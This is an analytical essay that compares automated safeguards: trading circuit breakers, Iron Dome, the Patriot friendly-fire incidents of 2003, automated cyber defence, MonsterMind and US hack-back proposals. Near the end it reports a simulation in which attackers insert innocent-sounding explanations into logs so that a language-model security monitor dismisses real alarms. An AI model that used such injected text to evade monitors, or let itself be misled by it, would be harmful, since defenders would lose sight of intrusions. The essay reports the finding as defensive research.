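On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%. The following year, American exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which automatically halt all share trading when prices fall too far in a day. The current thresholds, given in NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), are based on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen from the previous day's close.

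| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 p.m. During a halt, investors can place certain orders or cancel existing ones, but no trades go through. An auction then sets a new price for each share. The system is still in use, and NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) reminds member firms about an industry-wide test on 11 April.

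Choosing the thresholds has been difficult. The exchanges' own review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), describes how the original thresholds were falls of a fixed number of points in the Dow. In 1988 a fall of 250 points meant a loss of 12%. As share prices rose, the same fall became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points in early 1997, but when the Dow fell that far in October, the loss was only 4.54%. Prices had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the market had stayed open.

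That was the first time the circuit breakers had ever stopped trading. The halt lasted half an hour. Prices then fell again and within 24 minutes reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The circuit breakers had worked as designed, but their thresholds were out of date. A threshold for launching missiles could also go out of date, for example if an opponent built faster missiles or began testing them more often, and it might never get a trial run.

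### Five seconds in May 2010

In the "flash crash" on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% in 13 minutes and then recovered most of the loss within minutes. The fall didn't reach the 10% then required for a market-wide halt. A much shorter pause in trading one product, the E-mini, stopped the slide. The E-mini is a contract that lets traders bet on the future level of the S&P 500.

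An investor's computer program sold about 35,000 E-minis between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders were also selling, many of them by computer, and the price fell by 5% within four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM's *Flash Crash* (2011) explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but not complete a trade. The pause was meant to prevent a chain of automatic sell orders, each triggered by the price fall that the last one had caused.

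When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price rose. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving traders a chance to supply the orders the market needed. The company was praising its own product, but the American regulators agreed. They wrote that a pause can give traders time to reassess their strategies and give algorithms time to reset (reproduced in Misunderstood Finance, *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010*, 2010).

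The pause came at the exact low point of the day, as one would expect if it turned the market around. Prices might have been about to recover anyway, but this is less likely because the large seller's program kept selling until 2:51 p.m. Prices rose despite this selling, so other traders must have changed their behaviour.

The pause lasted only five seconds, so most of the traders who reacted in time were probably using computers, and it mainly gave those computers time to recalculate. The recovery was also incomplete. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but FIA's *CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* reports that there were still far fewer orders waiting than before the crash. The pause didn't apply to individual shares, some of which later traded for as little as a penny.

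FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a government committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if the next fall followed important news. Computers can recover in seconds from a fault in the trading itself, but if a bank has collapsed, people need time to find out which bank and how much it owes.

### The halts of March 2020

The present market-wide thresholds were first tested during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the index fell by 7% on four of eight consecutive trading days. Each time, the exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes.

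| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after every halt, but the drop never reached 13%. The halts may still have worked, because investors had good reason to think companies were worth less. A pause can give people time to work out a sensible price, which may be lower.

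The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. All the shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. However, the exchanges and large trading firms were reviewing their own system. The review's conclusion that price swings settled at about the level of January 2020, before the crisis, also conflicts with its detailed analysis, which found that swings in most shares settled at the much higher level typical of that spring.

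*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used records of individual trades and found that prices moved more sharply just after trading resumed, and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading also increased, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, so some investors seem to have used the halt to look for bargains.

The Chicago exchange still stopped its contracts by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts.

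### The magnet effect

A trading halt could also make people rush. If investors expect one, they may sell sooner to avoid being unable to sell later, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Suppose an investor needs cash by this evening. Selling during the panic loses £100 compared with waiting for a calmer price. If trading stops for the day, the investor misses a payment and loses £1,000, so selling makes sense once the chance of a halt is above 10%. If the halt would last only 15 minutes and lose the investor £125, selling makes sense only when that chance is above 80%. Every sale makes a halt more likely for everybody else. This resembles the red-button game, in which people attacked because they might lose the chance to act.

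In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker. In their model, price swings and trading increase sharply as the market nears the threshold for a halt, which makes a halt more likely. Real data supported the model's predictions. According to MIT Sloan, the model also showed that circuit breakers generally lower share prices, and Chen questioned whether the market needed so many halts in March 2020, when it was reacting to a real economic shock.

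The best-known example comes from China, which introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it reached both again within half an hour of the opening, hitting the 7% threshold about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

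The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, anyone who still wanted to sell knew that another small drop would trap them until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and encouraged speculation. It also found a magnet effect near the thresholds. But there were other reasons for the market to fall that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

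*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at individual shares that were rising towards their own daily price limits while the wider market collapsed. On one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of a general halt. The sample was small, but the result suggests that one automatic limit can strengthen the effect of another.

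The American evidence from 2020 mostly suggests the opposite. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts instead of rushing to sell. The MWCB Working Group adds that on 11 March the market fell by 6.07% without going on to reach the 7% threshold for a halt. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when traders had barely had time to see the threshold approaching. Only the halt on 18 March followed a gradual fall.

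The difference between the countries is probably due in large part to what happens after the threshold. An American investor caught by a 7% fall could trade again in 15 minutes, with the next halt six percentage points away, while a Chinese investor was about to lose access until the following day. The American halt of October 1997 was more like the Chinese ones, because its second threshold was also nearby and would shut the market, and prices fell quickly when trading resumed. The MWCB Working Group draws no conclusion about whether a magnet effect exists near 20%, where the American market would close for the day, because the market has never come close to that threshold under the present system.

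Designers may be able to weaken the effect by choosing a different trigger. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in theory that the effect is weaker if a halt depends on how violently prices are moving instead of on how far they have fallen.

In a crisis, a pause meant to prevent haste can calm people if they expect to be able to act afterwards, but it makes them rush if they think it will take away their last chance.

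### Iron Dome and the pressure to retaliate

Israel has used Iron Dome against short-range rockets since 2011. A radar detects the launch, and a computer calculates where the rocket will land. The system fires an interceptor only if the rocket threatens people or something valuable. Soldiers supervise the system, but towns next to Gaza have about 15 seconds' warning, so the soldiers depend heavily on the computer's calculation.

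Nobody in the Israeli government could deliberate in those 15 seconds, but Iron Dome may give the cabinet more time afterwards. An intercepted rocket creates much less immediate public pressure to retaliate or invade than one that kills a family. Iron Dome automates protection, and the cabinet still decides whether to retaliate.

Supporters of this argument usually cite November 2012, when Palestinian groups in Gaza fired about 1,500 rockets in eight days. According to Israeli army figures, Iron Dome intercepted 421 rockets and 58 landed in built-up areas, a success rate of 88% against rockets that threatened those areas. Six Israelis died. The Israeli government had called up tens of thousands of reservists for an invasion but accepted a ceasefire instead, whereas it had invaded four years earlier, when it did not have Iron Dome.

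Comparing two wars can't prove much, and the later wars don't settle the matter either. In 2012 Israel was also two months from an election, the United States was urging restraint, and a new Egyptian government was able to mediate. Rocket and mortar fire killed only four people in Israel during the war of 2008–09, so the number of deaths can't by itself explain why the government invaded then but not in 2012.

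| War in Gaza | Iron Dome in use | Length | Ground invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | No | 22 days | Yes |
| 2012 | Yes | 8 days | No |
| 2014 | Yes | 50 days | Yes |
| 2021 | Yes | 11 days | No |
| From October 2023 | Yes | About two years, with a truce in early 2025 | Yes |

Israel invaded in two of the four wars in which it had Iron Dome. In both, its opponents had found ways to attack that the system's interceptors could not stop. The 2014 invasion was aimed mainly at tunnels that Hamas had dug under the border. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets while its fighters broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people. Iron Dome seems to have reduced the pressure that rockets create, and Hamas then found other ways to create it.

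The interception rate is also in dispute. Michael Armstrong, a Canadian operations researcher, compared damage and casualties across several conflicts and estimated that Iron Dome stopped less than a third of the threatening rockets in 2012 and between 59% and 75% in 2014. If he is right about 2012, much of the calm came from shelters and warning sirens, or from a public belief that Iron Dome worked better than it did. That belief may matter as much as the real rate in relieving pressure on a cabinet.

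### Did it make wars longer?

Critics reply that good protection makes it easier for a country to keep fighting. If rockets do little damage, voters have less reason to demand a ceasefire, and politicians have less reason to look for a settlement. Amir Peretz, the defence minister who had pushed for Iron Dome, called it a stopgap and said that only diplomacy would bring real quiet. The 2014 war, which lasted 50 days, fits this argument, and so does Powell's model, in which missile defence makes a state more willing to risk war.

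Iron Dome may have eased the pressure on Israel's cabinet to invade immediately, but also the pressure to make peace soon.

Israel's confrontation with Iran shows both effects on a larger scale, although the defence there relied mostly on longer-range systems such as Arrow. In April 2024 Iran launched about 300 drones and missiles at Israel. Israel, the United States and other countries shot down nearly all of them. President Biden urged Israel to "take the win", and Israel waited five days before launching a small strike. This is probably the clearest case of leaders using the time a defence gave them to choose a milder response. If the missiles had killed hundreds of people, Biden would have found it much harder to argue for restraint.

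That restraint ended in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran and Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in 12 days. In February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. Israel's missile defences may have encouraged it to strike first, because it could expect to survive the reply. Israel also had other reasons to attack, above all Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran's own defences were weak by then.

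A limited stock of interceptors also creates a deadline, because leaders who see it running low may feel they have to destroy the launchers quickly. An attacker can use up the stock by firing large numbers of cheap rockets, since a simple rocket may cost a few hundred dollars and an Iron Dome interceptor costs roughly $50,000. At the end of 2025, the Israeli army received its first operational Iron Beam, a laser weapon that costs a few dollars a shot. A laser has no interceptors to run out of, but it works poorly in cloud and its beam has to stay on each target for several seconds.

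Iron Dome has also reacted to false alarms. In March 2018 it fired about 20 interceptors at machine-gun bullets from Gaza, because the army had made the system's settings too sensitive. The mistake cost about a million dollars and sent people to their shelters, but it killed nobody and didn't start a war.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The American Patriot system does a similar job against aircraft and larger missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

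On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The aircraft didn't respond to an electronic identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado. A British inquiry found that the computer's definition of a hostile missile was too broad, and that the crew's training hadn't prepared them to recognize false alarms. The battery also lacked the communications equipment it needed to compare its radar data with other units' data. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have corrected the classification as the aircraft changed course.

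The army then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby as a holding measure. On 2 April a Patriot computer falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. According to later accounts, an officer told the crew to make the launchers ready, perhaps not realizing that the system was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Patriots also hit two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so this was about one loss per 20,000 missions. But Patriots hit only about 11 targets altogether, so about one in every five or six was friendly. So many friendly aircraft were flying that even a low error rate made them a large share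 of the hits. The same arithmetic makes most peacetime alarms false when real attacks are rare.

The Board concluded that the system was too automatic and that operators had learned to trust it too much. It recommended giving them more control. But a crew that takes longer to check each target may fail to stop a real missile.

### What carries over to a nuclear or cyber crisis

The three fields differ in whether people can undo a mistake, how good the trigger is, and whether anyone tries to beat the system.

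| System | Can people undo a mistake? | Quality of the trigger | Does anyone adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor shutdown | Yes, by restarting | High; engineers can test it repeatedly | No, except in sabotage |
| Trading halt | Mostly, by reopening the market | Exact, but people may set it too low or too high | Yes, traders try to sell first |
| Iron Dome | The interceptor is lost, usually with little harm | Good for rockets, with some false alarms | Yes, with tunnels, raids and larger salvos |
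| Patriot in 2003 | No, once it hits an aircraft | Poor at telling some friendly aircraft from missiles | Not in these incidents |

Reactors are the strongest guide to how people behave in the first minutes of an emergency. Missile warning crews face the same flood of signals and the same temptation to settle on an early explanation. But reactors are a weak guide to situations that involve an opponent, who can learn about a safety system and adapt to it in a way that nuclear fuel cannot. Experience with reactors applies better to defending a power station's computers, where shutting down is often safe, than to using nuclear weapons.

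Stock markets include people who react to the machine and to each other, and the Chinese halts show that a pause can go badly wrong when people expect it to shut them out. But an exchange can stop every trader at the same moment, so nobody gains by acting during the pause. In a crisis between two hostile states, no authority can freeze both sides' missiles for 15 minutes. A company that controls its own network is somewhere in between, because it can halt its own computers but not an intruder's.

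Of the three cases, missile defence is the most like an international crisis, because it involves real enemies, frightened voters and leaders who have to answer for the dead. But its successes are a poor guide to nuclear war, because nuclear warheads do far more damage. If a defence stops 90 of 100 rockets threatening a city, the other ten may kill a few people, and the cabinet can still choose to wait. Ten nuclear warheads would explode if the same defence stopped 90 of 100, so leaders who expected that result would have little reason to feel calm. An opponent could also cancel the benefit by building more warheads.

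The Patriot's failures are much more relevant to nuclear launch on warning. Much like the officers in such a system, Patriot crews had a short deadline, a computer that reported high confidence, and no way to call back a missile. The Patriot crews also had far more practice than any nuclear crew could get, because real aircraft flew past them every day.

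## Automated cyber defence

Most automated cyber defence acts only on the defender's own network. Software watches for signs of an intrusion, such as a program that suddenly encrypts thousands of files, and acts without waiting for a person. It may cut a machine off from the network, disable an account whose password somebody seems to have stolen, or block traffic from a suspicious address. These are holding actions, because a technician can reconnect the machine, reopen the account or lift the block.

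Backups do a different job. Restoring one overwrites any work done since the last copy, so people usually decide when to do it. But a backup that an intruder can't reach means the company can recover later, which makes it easier to spend time checking a doubtful alarm. Criminals understand this too. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, reports that ransomware groups now deliberately attack backups. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key.)

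Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that companies lawfully monitor and block traffic on their own networks, whereas striking back at an attacker's computers, or "hacking back", usually means acting on somebody else's network.

### How fast intruders move

The best figures come from companies that investigate break-ins. They also sell defences, and they see only the victims who hire them.

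Sophos's *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. The median intruder took 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls accounts and passwords on many company networks, and data theft typically came about three days after entry. In the fastest of the more than 750 incidents covered by Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), intruders stole data within 72 minutes of getting in. That figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). The two data-theft figures are compatible because Sophos's describes a typical attack, and most of its clients were small organizations.

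The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports a shorter time of 29 minutes, which is how long criminals took on average to get from the first machine to another. Mandiant's figure of 22 seconds is the shortest, but it is the median time for a handover between criminal groups. Criminals who break into a network often hand it over to a second group that carries out the attack. The median handover took more than eight hours in 2022, and it is faster now because the first group often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

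Defenders are much slower than attackers. In Mandiant's data, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Sophos reported a median of three days overall, with two days for clients it was already monitoring and five for those that called it in afterwards. Automating the response doesn't shorten the time before the first alert, so it does little against spies who haven't been detected.

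### What a containment step gains

Suppose an intruder logs in with a stolen password at 11 p.m., and the software raises an alarm at 11:20. This timing is realistic because Sophos found that criminals launched 88% of ransomware attacks outside business hours.

| The intruder's next step | Time after entry | Time left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to a second machine (average) | 29 minutes | 9 minutes |
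| Steals data (fastest quarter) | 72 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Goes after Active Directory (median) | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 4 minutes |
| Steals data (typical) | 79 hours | 78.5 hours |

If the software isolates the first machine within three minutes, the intruder has not yet reached a second. An analyst on night duty might take half an hour. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) uses a median close to that, 28.7 minutes, in its simulation of a large company's network. The analyst would act at 11:50 p.m., about 20 minutes after the intruder had reached a second machine but before any theft. In a company with no night shift, the first analyst arrives at 8 a.m., more than five and a half hours after the intruder targeted Active Directory.

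Automatic isolation therefore gains 27 minutes for the company with a night shift and more than eight and a half hours for the company without one. Hiring somebody to answer alarms at night would give the second company most of the same benefit. A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, might do the same, because it could have made the stolen password useless. That step was missing in 59% of Sophos's cases. As with missiles on submarines, other measures can provide some of the time that automation provides.

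The example also assumes the intruder has only one way in. An intruder with a stolen password can log in from another machine, so the software would also have to disable the account.

### When the software isolates the wrong machine

The threshold for a leader facing an uncertain alarm, F/(F + L), also applies here. F is now the harm from isolating a machine by mistake, and L is the extra harm from waiting during a real attack. The values below are invented.

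| Machine | Cost of a mistake (F) | Damage from waiting (L) | Isolate if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | £200 | £50,000 | 0.4% |
| Server that holds a hospital's test results | £200,000 | £1 million | 17% |
| Computer that controls a glass furnace | £5 million | £1 million | 83% |

Software can isolate the laptop on very weak evidence. It needs strong evidence to isolate the furnace, because molten glass that cools and sets can ruin the equipment. The hospital is the hardest case, because money is a poor measure of the harm to a patient whose blood test results arrive too late.

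The cost of a mistake depends heavily on how quickly somebody can undo it. If the hospital loses £50,000 for every hour without its server, the £200,000 in the table covers four hours offline. If a technician could reconnect it in ten minutes, the cost would fall to about £8,300 and the threshold to less than 1%. A hospital might gain more by practising reconnection than by buying a more accurate detector.

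In April 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a vital part of Windows XP for a virus and quarantined it. Computers around the world kept restarting or lost their network connections. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed operations and turned away emergency patients who had no serious injuries. McAfee soon withdrew the update. Quarantining a file is reversible in principle, but this mistake left many computers unable to receive a correction over the network, so technicians had to repair them one by one.

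Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, suggest that the owner of such software specify which machines it may act on, at what times, how sensitive the data may be and which steps it may take. One of their imagined cases shows why the permitted times matter. A company is moving its data to a new system, with full approval, but its security software has no information about the move. The software detects somebody renaming files in bulk on an important server, which is typical of ransomware, and isolates the server, cutting off the company's customers.

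Kang and colleagues propose letting software take quickly reversible steps on its own only while its owner keeps passing drills in reversing them. They would also measure the chance that a qualified person could step in before it was too late, which would give auditors a figure to check instead of a general promise of human oversight. The framework has so far been applied only to hypothetical cases.

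### Results from real and simulated networks

Microsoft runs one of the largest systems of this kind. The company says that the system acts only when it is more than 99.99% confident of an attack, and that it halts ransomware in three minutes on average. If that confidence is accurate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its responses are to false alarms. But the software could still isolate the wrong machine, because high confidence that a network is under attack doesn't imply high confidence that a particular machine is involved.

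Microsoft's *Improving AI-based defenses to disrupt human-operated ransomware* (2022) describes an attack that the company's software identified when criminals had encrypted files on 3.9% of an organization's devices. Microsoft chose this case as an example of success, so it doesn't show how much damage the software usually prevents. TechRadar's *Microsoft Defender will soon be a lot better at stopping corporate cyberattacks* reports that one aim was to give security teams more time to respond. This evidence doesn't show how the teams used that time.

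Most detectors' alarms are far less than 99.99% certain. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for parts of an attack that other tools have missed. Customers at 208 organizations judged 80% of the 1,088 alarms they reviewed to be correct. The figure was 81% for alarms about established intruders but 73% for alarms about initial entry, when a strange login may be an employee on holiday. The earliest alarms would give people the most time but are the most likely to be false. An accuracy of 73% is easily high enough for isolating the laptop in the table, but not for the furnace.

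Canale's simulation compared human and automatic containment directly, in an imaginary company with 200 employees and 73 attacks in one two-day run.

| | A person reviews every alarm | A language model can act by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain them | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by people per day | 76 | 6 |

The model acted faster but contained about half as many attacks. It could dismiss alarms as well as isolate machines, and no person saw the attacks it dismissed. Much of the harm therefore came from automating dismissals. A company could let software isolate machines but have only people dismiss alarms, though Canale did not test this combination.

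The model took about 16 containment actions a day, and 2 of them were against innocent activity, such as an engineer dealing with an unrelated fault. When Canale raised the confidence required from 80% to 95%, the model took 14 actions a day and made 1.3 mistakes, so the share of actions that were mistakes fell only from about 12% to 9%. The two median times in the table come from different sets of attacks, so automation might look faster partly because the model acted on the easier ones.

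### Alert fatigue

People who receive too many false alarms stop checking alarms carefully. In Canale's simulation, the simplest detectors, which compare each event with a list of known warning signs, spotted 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Checking each false alarm for five minutes would take 387 hours, or 48 people working eight-hour days.

When the company could tolerate only ten false alarms a day, these detectors found no attacks. A method that combined weak signals about the same person or machine found 49% of attacks within that limit, and the best version found 71%. When Canale made the company ten times larger, the share of attacks that one of the better methods found within the limit fell from 62% to 32%.

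The language models that Canale tested dismissed about 90% of the remaining false alarms, but they also left 31% to 44% of the detected attacks without any alarm. Canale got better results by sending the most serious alarms straight to people and letting the model judge only the rest. With Google's Gemini 4, this arrangement found 61% of attacks with about six false alarms a day. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated runs, but it dismissed four in three later runs. The whole system found only 17% of attacks of kinds that nobody had tuned the rules for. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's methods found almost none of a test team's intrusions.

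Staff also cope with false alarms by writing exceptions into the detection rules. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such exceptions accumulate in rule collections and tend to stay there. An exception written for an old backup program could later hide an intruder who uses the same program.

Kutscher recommends treating even routine alarms as urgent, because a minor infection can now turn into a major attack within seconds. Tired analysts can't do that for thousands of alarms. This is probably the best argument for automatically isolating ordinary laptops, where a mistake does little harm and nobody has to wake up to decide.

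### Attackers who set off the defence

An attacker may want the defence to react. Many networks lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the employees' usernames can lock them all out by entering wrong passwords. In 2009 the Conficker worm, a program that spread partly by guessing passwords, caused such lockouts as a side effect. A firewall that automatically blocks hostile addresses has a similar weakness, because an attacker can sometimes forge the address of a bank or supplier and get it blocked. In the example of the data move, an intruder could rename files to make the software cut off the company's customers.

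One remedy is to limit what the software may do without approval. If it can isolate at most 20 of a company's 2,000 machines an hour, an attacker who triggers false alarms can take only 1% of the machines offline each hour. But the limit also helps real ransomware that spreads to more than 20 machines an hour. Kang and colleagues would never let the software take the most drastic step, cancelling everybody's login at once.

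Attackers can also trick the software into not reacting. Canale let a simulated attacker add text to the records that a language model would read, see whether the model dismissed the alarm, and try again. Against a small, cheap model, the attacker succeeded within eight tries in 56% of the cases that the model hadn't already dismissed. Against Gemini 4 the figure was 17%, and up to three more tries didn't raise it. Telling the model to ignore the alarm rarely worked. The successful texts gave an innocent explanation for the activity. Most attempts failed and made the model more likely to treat the activity as an attack, so trying this is risky for the attacker.

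### MonsterMind

In August 2014 the former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden told the magazine *Wired* about a secret program called MonsterMind. Zetter (2014) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was developing it to recognize foreign cyberattacks in records of internet traffic and stop them instantly. It could also strike back. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* reported that it would strike back without any human involvement, which created a risk of starting a war by accident.

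Most of what is public about MonsterMind comes from Snowden, and it isn't known whether the NSA finished the program or ever let it counterattack. Blocking and counterattacking should be judged separately. Blocking an attack at the border is similar to what a firewall does, and somebody can lift a mistaken block. Blocking would also require watching a great deal of private traffic, which was Snowden's other objection. A counterattack damages a computer in another country, and its owner may respond before anybody in Washington knows what has happened.

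According to SecurityWeek, Snowden worried mainly that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries. Somebody in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the program might then counterattack a Russian target that had nothing to do with the attack.

### Who attacked?

Attackers have misled investigators in this way. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, somebody broke into American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California, helped by a young Israeli. An automatic counterattack on the last visible address would have hit an internet provider in a friendly country during a military build-up.

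In 2018, hackers disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea using software that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Researchers found that the clues were forged, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The clues were meant to mislead human experts, but a program that compared the software with known North Korean tools might have immediately attributed the attack to North Korea.

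Even a high success rate isn't enough for repeated use. If a program identifies the attacker correctly 95% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it has a 64% chance of hitting at least one wrong target in 20 counterattacks.

A response can harm people who share equipment with the attacker, even when the attacker has been identified correctly. In 2014 Microsoft obtained a court order to take over internet addresses that criminals were using through No-IP, a small American company. Lawyers and a judge had considered the plan beforehand, but No-IP said that millions of its innocent users lost service.

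### Should companies be allowed to strike back?

American politicians have recently shown more interest in counterattacks, mostly by private companies. A bill introduced in August 2025 would let the president issue "letters of marque", the licences under which private ships once captured enemy vessels. According to Lawfare, the government last issued one in 1815, and the bill's powers go far beyond the scam operations named in its title. Congress had not acted on the bill by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*. In July, Senator Mike Lee introduced another bill with the same basic idea (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, 2026).

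SecDev's *Outsourcing Cyber War* describes a November 2025 bill under which an official would name foreign cyber threats, based partly on intelligence from private companies. SecDev objects that those companies could then influence the choice of targets and profit from attacking them.

On 12 August 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum that lets vetted companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, describes the safeguards. Officials must approve each operation, and each company must put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks its contract. If an operation strays onto an American system, the company must stop immediately and report it.

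Unlike MonsterMind, this requires a person to approve each attack beforehand. But that person can't identify everyone who might be hurt. Cooley warns that a hosting company may not learn of an operation running through its equipment until something breaks, and that targets may retaliate. Participants could face prosecution abroad, since an American contract doesn't protect them from foreign law. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* adds that the memorandum omits details that its success depends on.

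### Do cyberattacks lead to war?

The record so far is fairly reassuring for critics of MonsterMind, who fear that one cyberattack will lead to a larger one, and eventually to bombs. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 for *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019) and found that they seldom led to escalation. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared more than 1,800 cyberattacks with the fighting in Ukraine in the years after 2014 and found that the attacks had little or no effect on it. Hackers on both sides struggled to keep up with events on the battlefield.

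One reason may be that people see cyberattacks as less serious. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack that did the same damage. Leaders sometimes use cyberattacks to avoid a more violent response. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

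Cyberattacks do sometimes draw an armed response. In May 2019, shortly after stopping a cyberattack, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas's hackers were using. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, so the cyberattack didn't start the fighting.

This record is weaker evidence about automated counterattacks than it seems, because in nearly all the known cases people took days or months to decide how to respond, and often chose not to. A machine that responded within seconds would remove the delay that may have kept these incidents small. Researchers also know only about attacks that somebody made public.

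Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in 2019 that cyberattacks are poor tools for escalation because they take a long time to prepare and their effects are hard to predict. For an automatic counterattack to hit a well-defended target within seconds, a government would usually need to have broken into the target months earlier. As Ben Buchanan explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), this is dangerous because a government that finds an intruder in its power grid can't easily tell whether the intruder is there to deter an attack or to start one. Preparing an automatic counterattack could therefore cause alarm long before it was used.

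### Inside and outside the network

A good first guess is that automation gains time inside one's own network and loses it outside, but there are exceptions in both cases.

Isolating a machine can speed up an attack. A 2012 guide by NIST, the American standards agency, gives the example of a malicious program that keeps contacting another computer and destroys the data on its own machine if it gets no answer. Isolation also alerts the intruder that somebody has noticed. A spy with six hidden ways into a network may switch to the others after losing one, and a criminal may start encrypting files immediately. Investigators therefore sometimes watch an intruder quietly until they have found every way in, and an automatic system could ruin that plan by acting on the first one it finds.

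Acting on other people's computers can also be safe. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed Chinese spying software from about 4,250 American computers. The software included a command to delete itself, which French investigators had learned to send. The FBI first tested that the command did no other damage, and a court approved the operation in stages over several months. The operation did not depend on speed, and deleting the software was useful whoever had installed it, so nobody had to guess who the attacker was.

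The hardest case is a holding action that frightens an opponent. Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis, and software in one country detects an intruder and disconnects the army's command network from the outside world. For that country, the step is cautious and easy to reverse. But the intruder may have been the other country's intelligence service, which was reading messages to find out whether an attack was coming. It loses that source, and it knows that an army might also disconnect its networks just before attacking. The other government may therefore conclude that it has very little time to decide, even though the disconnection gave the first government more. This example is hypothetical, but NORAD would have reacted much the same way to an unexplained sensor failure.

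Regular drills might help, because an opponent who has seen the network disconnect every few weeks has less reason to panic when it happens in a crisis. But an army preparing to attack could pass off the disconnection as another drill.

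## AI agents that act before a person can

The language model in Canale's simulation could only isolate a machine or dismiss an alarm. An AI agent is a language model that can use many tools, for example to run programs, send messages or delete files. Its owner can't predict every step it will take, so they set rules, called standing permission, for what it may do alone, what needs a person's approval and when it must stop.

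### Freezing a payment

Suppose a bank uses an agent to look for fraud and gives it these rules.

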